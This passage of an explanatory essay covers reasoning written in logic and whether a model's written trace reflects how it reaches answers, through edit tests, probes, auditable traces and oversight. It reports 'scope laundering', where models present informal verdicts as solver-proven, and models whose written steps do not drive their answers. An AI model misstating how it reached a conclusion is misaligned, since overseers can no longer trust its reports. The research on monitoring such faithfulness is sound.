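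Models often labelled a statement as following from the contract, or contradicting it, when Z3 returned "neutral". The paper calls this scope laundering, because it makes an informal judgement look like the result of a formal proof. The rate ranged from 15.3% for GPT-OSS-120B to 52.5% for Qwen2.5-72B. Excluding invalid inputs lowered Qwen's rate to 28.6%, a surprisingly large drop given that only 15.6% of its code was still invalid after repairs. The true rate is therefore uncertain.

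Yet the models' verdicts were right more often than Z3's:

| Model | Model reads the text | Model judges the formulas | Z3 judges the formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 83.0% | 74.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 69.1% | 48.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 65.3% | 60.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 64.2% | 45.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 58.6% | 42.1% |

Z3's scores are low partly because code that didn't run counted as a wrong answer. The solver also had to work from the translation, even when it omitted conditions or included fabricated axioms. A model could make up for a bad formula by using other information about the contract. But its verdict then wouldn't follow from the formulas, so a lawyer who checked them wouldn't be checking the reasoning behind the verdict.

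The opposite error was much less common. In 0.7% of cases for GPT-OSS and 4.4% for Claude, Z3 correctly found that a statement followed or was contradicted, but the model did not.

The laundering rates measure how often models' verdicts disagreed with Z3's, not how often models lied about running a solver. The models seem to have had no way to run Z3 while giving their verdicts, but the rates leave out cases where a model guessed the same verdict as Z3 without running it.

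False claims of having run code seem rare when models can run it. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports a few invented calculations, all from smaller models, on 436 problems in which the graded answer had to come from a program's output.

The legal results also raise a problem for Huang and Deng's remedy, which assumes that the formula matches the question. If the software had replaced every model's verdict with Z3's, all five models would have scored lower. When the verdicts disagree, a safer design would show the user both, along with the formulas. The user could then check whether the translation left something out or the model assumed something that the contract doesn't state.

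## What could reasoning written in logic show about how a model thinks?

Reasoning written in logic gives researchers an exact record of what a model has asserted and a way to test whether its answer depends on those assertions. It doesn't directly show how the model thinks, because a model can write correct steps and still reach its answer some other way. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Ye, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case in which Gemma-2-9B answered 99% of a set of simple logic questions correctly, yet on average became more confident in the right answer when the researchers corrupted a step of the written reasoning.

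### What logic adds to prose

If a model writes, "Ben reports to Ana and Cai reports to him, so she is senior enough to see the file," a researcher has to decide how many steps this contains, what each one depends on, and whether "senior enough" refers to the company's rule or is the model's own idea. Steps s1 to s3 from the first section leave much less to interpret. Each is separate and lists its premises, so software can find the first one that fails. The researcher can also change a fact and have an interpreter calculate what the answer should become.

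When a model reasons in prose, researchers often use a second model to identify the premises of each step. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) uses GPT-5 to find the earlier steps that each step relies on, and *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (2025) uses OpenAI's o1. The second model can misidentify these premises. A model that reasons in logic can also list the wrong premises for its own step, but a solver can test whether the listed premises are sufficient, as PROOF-R1's checker does.

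### What parsed proofs revealed

*Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (Saparov and He, 2022) got around this problem with questions whose answers software could parse. Its dataset, ProntoQA, contains chains of rules such as "Every cat is a carnivore", often with invented words like "wumpus" so that a model can't rely on facts about cats from its training data. The models answered in equally simple sentences, which a parser turned back into logic.

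The researchers checked whether each step was valid, whether it made one inference or skipped some, and whether it helped reach the goal. For example, if the task is to show that Fae the cat is not herbivorous, the step "Fae is a mammal" is valid but leads away from that goal.

The best model was a version of InstructGPT. On the longest problems with invented words, about 93% of its steps followed strictly from earlier ones and about 6% were invalid. These figures are approximate because the paper's categories add up to slightly more than 100%. When a proof failed, the first departure from the correct proof was usually a valid step in the wrong direction. The model could deduce but was poor at planning, which the researchers could not have learned from its final answers alone.

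Models have since become much better at such questions. Gemma-2-9B scored 99% on ProntoQA. But small models can still write many invalid steps, as Qwen2.5-7B did on ProverQA. Search also remains a weakness, as PROLONG's traces and Tran and Saparov's citation networks showed.

### Traces designed for auditing

A model can also learn to write reasoning that software can parse. Leng, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-structured LLM Reasoners Can Be Rigorously Audited*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to write each step as a function with a name, inputs and an output. For a medical risk score, a simplified trace might look like this:

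```
analyze_input(question)       -> rules: age, blood pressure, diabetes
get_data(age)                 -> 71
evaluate_rule(age)            -> 1 point
get_data(blood pressure)      -> 128/82
evaluate_rule(blood pressure) -> 0 points
sum_rules(1, 0)               -> 1 point
```

The format resembles Python, but no interpreter runs it. The model writes the outputs itself, so a step can involve any kind of judgement, including reading a doctor's note. Software can still detect that the trace lists three rules but evaluates only two.

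The model first imitated traces by Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 3.7. Reinforcement learning then rewarded right answers in the correct format. Leng and colleagues trained another copy in the same way to reason in ordinary prose:

| Test | Prose | Semi-structured |
|---|---|---|
| Medical calculations with a formula | 75.9% | 83.6% |
| Medical calculations with a list of rules | 38.4% | 43.2% |
| Average of all ten tests | 59.1% | 59.9% |

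The paper's headline result is a lead of nearly ten points over other models of similar size on the training tasks. The lead over the prose copy on those tasks was under three points, and across all ten tests the two were practically equal, so the format did not reduce accuracy on average.

Two of the audits on the rule-based calculations gave these results:

| Check | Traces that failed | Right answers among failures | Right answers among passes |
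|---|---|---|---|
| One evaluation step for each rule | 14.0% | 21% | 47% |
| Points added up correctly | 20.3% | 26% | 48% |

A failed check is a useful warning that the answer may be wrong, but more than half the traces that passed also had wrong answers. Some checks don't predict whether the answer is right. On the formula tasks, 49% of the traces failed a test of exact arithmetic, yet their answers were right as often as those of the other traces, probably because the benchmark accepts answers within a tolerance.

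Leng and colleagues also tried an audit that needs no handwritten checks. It estimates how typical a trace is, using only the order of its step names. On the formula tasks, up to 97% of the most typical third of traces had right answers, compared with about 72% of the least typical third. The method didn't work for Claude Sonnet 3.5 on the rule-based tasks, where typical traces were, if anything, less accurate.

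These audits can show that a model failed to write down the prescribed procedure, but when a model does write it down, they can't show that it used the procedure to reach its answer.

### Drawing out a model's knowledge as clauses

Logic can also record a model's claims about a subject. *On LLM-generated Logic Programs and their Inference Execution Methods* (Tarau, 2025) describes DeepLLM, a system that starts from a short phrase, prompts a model to break it down, and then prompts it about each result in turn, down to a chosen depth. The system stores the answers as Horn clauses. Another model call can rate each new fact or rule, and the system drops those rated below a threshold.

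An interpreter can then work out everything that follows from the generated clauses. Tarau uses a forward procedure like Datalog's because the clauses often contain loops that would make Prolog run forever.

The clauses are much cruder than the supervision program. They have no variables, and each phrase is an indivisible symbol. For example, a model produced the phrases "Increased accident risk" and "Higher collision likelihood" about tailgating, and these have no connection unless a rule links them. Tarau also warns that the model may have linked two phrases only because they are similar in meaning, so ":-" in such a program doesn't always mean "if".

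A second kind of program lists the consequences of an action and marks the unwanted ones as false. If all the consequences of tailgating are marked false, the program derives that tailgating is false, which Tarau reads as advice against it. The program works as advice, but it doesn't record what the model believes, since the model presumably believes that tailgating increases the risk of an accident.

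Even a good set of clauses shows only what a model asserts when asked, and the model may not use those clauses when it reasons. A researcher could test whether it does by deriving conclusions from them that the model has never stated, then asking the model about those conclusions in a new conversation. If the model often disagreed with them, that would suggest that the clauses are separate associations rather than beliefs the model applies together.

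### Editing the trace and letting the model continue

The most direct way to find out whether a model uses its written reasoning is to change the reasoning. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, using a 175-billion-parameter assistant and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In one test, they cut the reasoning short and asked for the answer, and in another, they inserted a mistake and let the model continue from there.

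Cutting the reasoning short changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of mostly elementary science questions. The model could evidently answer most of the science questions without writing any reasoning first. Larger models' answers depended less on the written reasoning on most of the tasks.

Lanham and colleagues inserted mistakes into a model's prose reasoning and counted how often its answer changed. They couldn't count how often it changed to the answer that followed from the mistake, because nobody had worked out what each mistake should lead to. In one problem, 30% of people own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The researchers changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning. The model correctly continued to 6%, but no option had that value, and it chose 4.67%.

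An interpreter can work that out for any edit to a logic program.

#### A proposed experiment

In a proposed experiment, the model is given the story about Ana, Ben and Cai, which also mentions a colleague called Dan, and is asked whose files Ana may read.

1. The model writes the five-line program, then its proof steps and its answer, without an interpreter. The researcher keeps the cases where the program and the answer, Ben and Cai, are both right.
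2. The researcher deletes everything after the program and changes `supervises(ben,cai)` to `supervises(ben,dan)`.
3. The model continues from the edited program and gives a new answer.
4. Prolog runs the edited program and returns Ben and Dan.

The measure is the share of trials in which the model's new answer matches Prolog's. The question should be open, as it is here, because the right answer to a yes-or-no question about Cai would be "no" after the edit, and models also tend to answer "no" when they lose track of a long deduction.

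| New answer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Ben and Dan | The model followed the edited program |
| Ben and Cai | It relied on the story, or on earlier reasoning |
| Anything else | It made a mistake in the deduction |

High agreement would show that the program's text controls the answer under these conditions. The model might still be able to produce the original answer without the program, but follow the text when it implies a different answer.

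Low agreement with Prolog is harder to interpret, because the model may be ignoring its program or may have noticed that the edit contradicts the story and sensibly corrected it. The researcher therefore also needs to test the model on the edited program without the story. If the model matches Prolog in 55 of 100 trials with the story and 90 of 100 without it, the model can do the deduction, and most of the mismatches in the trials with the story are due to the story. The model's continuation may then show whether it openly corrected the edited fact or used the original one without saying so.

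Reasoning models need a third version of the test because they often solve the problem in prose before writing the program, as described in the previous section. The researcher should run the test both with that prose and without it.

Edits that shouldn't change the answer are a useful control. *Beyond Surface Forms* (2026) uses a theorem prover to alter the logical form of questions without changing the correct answer, then checks whether models still give it. Here, the researcher could add the unrelated fact `supervises(eve,fay)`. If the model's answer about Ana's permissions changes, the model is reacting to the presence of an edit rather than its meaning. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) also includes paraphrases, as well as deliberately wrong steps, among its edits.

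#### The closest existing results

Somov and colleagues ran a similar test, though not on logic programs. In one of their four tasks, a model traced the variables in a short Python function line by line and then predicted the output. The researchers changed a value in the trace and asked again:

| Model | Answer fits its own trace | Answer fits the edited trace |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 26% | 26% |
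| Llama-3.1-70B | 60% | 47% |
| Qwen3-235B | 74% | 17% |

The largest model, Qwen3-235B, was the most consistent with its own trace and the least responsive when the trace was edited. Somov and colleagues conclude that capable models compute the output directly from the code. That is plausible, but the code was still in the prompt and contradicted the edited value, so Qwen3-235B may have been right to ignore that value. Qwen's reasoning mode was also turned off.

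Models followed edits that introduced an error more readily than edits that corrected one. A person overseeing a model would mostly be making corrections, so the proposed experiment should also start from wrong programs and repair them.

Ye and colleagues measured confidence instead of answers. They corrupted one step, removed everything after it, and calculated

100 × (*margin before* − *margin after*) / |*margin before*|

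where the margin is how strongly the model prefers the right answer to the best alternative. On ProntoQA the average was 84 for Llama-3.1-8B, which means that it lost most of its preference for the right answer. It was 21 for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B and −53 for Gemma. The same kind of trace can therefore be essential to one model and useless to another. The method can't fully separate the effect of the mistake from that of the missing steps, which is another reason to let the model continue.

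### Comparing the trace with activity inside the model

An edit shows whether the text affects the answer, but not what the model computes in between. To study that computation, researchers examine activations, the numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next. They often train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict some property from the activations.

Language models carry out short deductions in recognisable stages. In three models, *A Implies B* (2024) identified four groups of attention heads, the components that move information between words. One group finds the relevant rule, another moves it to where it is used, a third processes the facts, and the last selects the answer. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 11 rules of logic in three model families and also found that early, middle and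 late layers do different parts of the work. Both papers used problems of only a few steps.

Zhong, He and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Think with DAGs*, looked for the structure of whole proofs in a model's activations. A DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is a set of points joined by arrows that never form a loop. In a proof, the arrows run from premises to conclusions, much as PROOF-R1 links each step to its dependencies. The researchers gave Qwen3-14B a ProofWriter problem together with one statement at a time from its proof. Probes on the activations could partly predict how far along the proof each statement was and which statements were directly connected. The recovered structure became clearer as the model wrote reasoning that led to a right answer, but stayed about the same when the answer turned out to be wrong.

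Zhong and colleagues then nudged the activations of a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, towards the correct proof. Among 363 continuations of reasoning that had originally failed, the number of right answers rose from 47 to 63 with one nudge and to 73 with three. The nudges barely affected reasoning that had originally succeeded. This suggests the structure matters to the answer. But the nudges were calculated from the correct proof, so they may also have given the model information it didn't have. A stricter test would push the model towards a particular wrong proof and see whether it reaches that proof's conclusion.

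#### Deduction without a trace

Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, trained small networks from scratch on Horn clauses written in symbols instead of English. Each network learned to answer every problem both directly and after written steps, without access to one answer while producing the other. Direct answers were less accurate than answers after written steps in networks with 8 layers, but about as accurate in networks with 128 layers for proofs up to the depth used in training.

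Researchers used a probe to predict whether each symbol in a problem was provable, and compared the predictions with a logic solver's results. The predictions improved as the networks got deeper, even for symbols the question wasn't about. The networks therefore seem to do something like Datalog's forward procedure inside their layers. However, written steps still worked better on proofs deeper than those in training.

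These are toy networks with several aids that ordinary language models lack, but they show that a network can carry out a deduction without writing any of it down.

#### Does the stated rule match the one in use?

*Compositional Representations of Logic in Large Language Models* (2025), a Brown University thesis, examines whether a model uses the same internal representation to apply a rule and to state it. A small Llama 3.1 model was given labelled objects, such as blue triangles and red circles, and had to work out the hidden rule, for example "blue or a circle". It labelled a new object and then stated the rule. If one internal representation produced both answers, changing it should change both the label and the stated rule.

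For the two rules it has results for, the thesis reports interventions that changed the label but none that also changed the stated rule. When the experimenters replaced the label in the text with its opposite, the model stated a different rule about 90% of the time. The thesis concludes that the model probably constructs the rule after giving the label, partly to fit it.

This evidence is preliminary. The activation experiment ran once per rule, and the model was too small to label objects and state rules reliably at the same time. The two results also seem hard to reconcile, since in both cases the label had changed before the model stated its rule. A changed label is new evidence about the rule, so revising the rule to fit it may be reasonable rather than an after-the-fact excuse.

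Combining both methods would give a better test. After changing `supervises(ben,cai)` in the program, a researcher could use a probe to see whether the model still represents Ben as above Cai. If it does, but its written steps contradict this, the trace doesn't match the internal computation. The researcher would also have to show that the model uses what the probe finds. In another of Ye and colleagues' tests, a probe could read the depth of nested brackets from Gemma's activations with 82% accuracy, although Gemma got every bracket problem wrong.

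### Could such traces help people oversee AI?

Tomek Korbak and colleagues argued in 2025 that when models reason in readable text, people have a chance to notice a harmful plan before the model acts on it. They warned that this chance is fragile and could disappear as models and training methods change.

If a model's reasoning were written in logic, software could do some of this monitoring. Suppose a company lets a model decide who may read which files. For each permission, software could list the facts and rules behind it, then check the facts against the staff database and the rules against the approved policy. It could also delete a fact that ought to be irrelevant, such as someone's nationality, and test whether the decision changes. If the reasoning were in prose, a person or another model would have to read every explanation and might miss a false premise.

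This only works if the program determines the decision. The surest way is to run the program in an interpreter and act on its result. The model could still invent a fact to produce a particular outcome, but the fact would then be in the program, where someone could check it.

If the model makes the decision itself, its developers need to measure how much that decision depends on the trace, separately for each model and task. On a fact-checking task tested by Somov and colleagues, models averaged 82% without writing any intermediate record, and they often kept their verdict after the researchers edited the record. In chemistry grading, where the score is a sum of points in a rubric, the models averaged only 27% without the rubric, and the strongest models mostly followed the edits. These results suggest that a trace is better evidence when the model couldn't have solved the problem without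 it. But more capable models can solve more problems without a trace, and Vompa and Tammet warn that better internal reasoning could make AI systems harder to audit.

### Objections and replies

#### The format may change the thinking

A model that has to write Horn clauses may reason differently from one that writes freely, so its clauses may be poor evidence of how it normally thinks. Leng and colleagues found similar scores for prose and structured traces, but this doesn't show that the reasoning is the same, since two methods can be equally accurate and still work differently.

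There is evidence that the format of a model's reasoning affects how much its answer depends on that reasoning. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) had models split a question into smaller ones and answer those first. Corrupting this reasoning changed the final answer much more often than corrupting an ordinary chain of thought did. This is useful for oversight, which aims to make the model depend on something people can check. A researcher who wants to study ordinary reasoning should instead let the model write prose and translate it into logic afterwards, accepting that the translation will introduce errors.

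#### The real work may happen elsewhere

A model can solve the problem in prose before it writes the program, or in its activations before it writes anything. Withholding the problem's values, as described in the previous section, can prevent the model from solving it in prose first, and the edit test can reveal both kinds of early solution.

Developers could also train models to depend on their traces. *LIFT* (2025) proposes such training and measures its effect partly by how much less likely the answer becomes when a step and everything after it are removed. Somov and colleagues trained two 8-billion-parameter models to prefer answers that follow an edited record over answers that ignore it. In chemistry grading, the share of Qwen3-8B's answers that fitted the record both before and after an edit increased from 52% to 73%. In fact-checking, its accuracy rose from 63% to 92%, but that share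 stayed at about 30%. A model can therefore become more accurate and more consistent with its own record without learning to follow a corrected one. Such training could also teach a model to accept every edit, including false ones.

#### Much reasoning is not deduction

Some reasoning doesn't consist of applying rules to facts, such as choosing a hypothesis, weighing conflicting evidence or judging whether an analogy holds. A logic program contains only the result of such a judgement, as a premise like `reliable(witness1)`, and not the thinking behind it. Forcing that thinking into clauses could produce something like Tarau's associations, which look like rules but don't support reliable conclusions.

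A semi-structured trace is a reasonable compromise. It can include a step called `assess_witness` that outputs a judgement in prose, while software checks that the step took place and that later steps used its result. The trace then shows where the judgement entered the argument and which conclusions depend on it. To find out why the model made that judgement, a researcher would still have to vary the evidence about the witness or study the model's activations.
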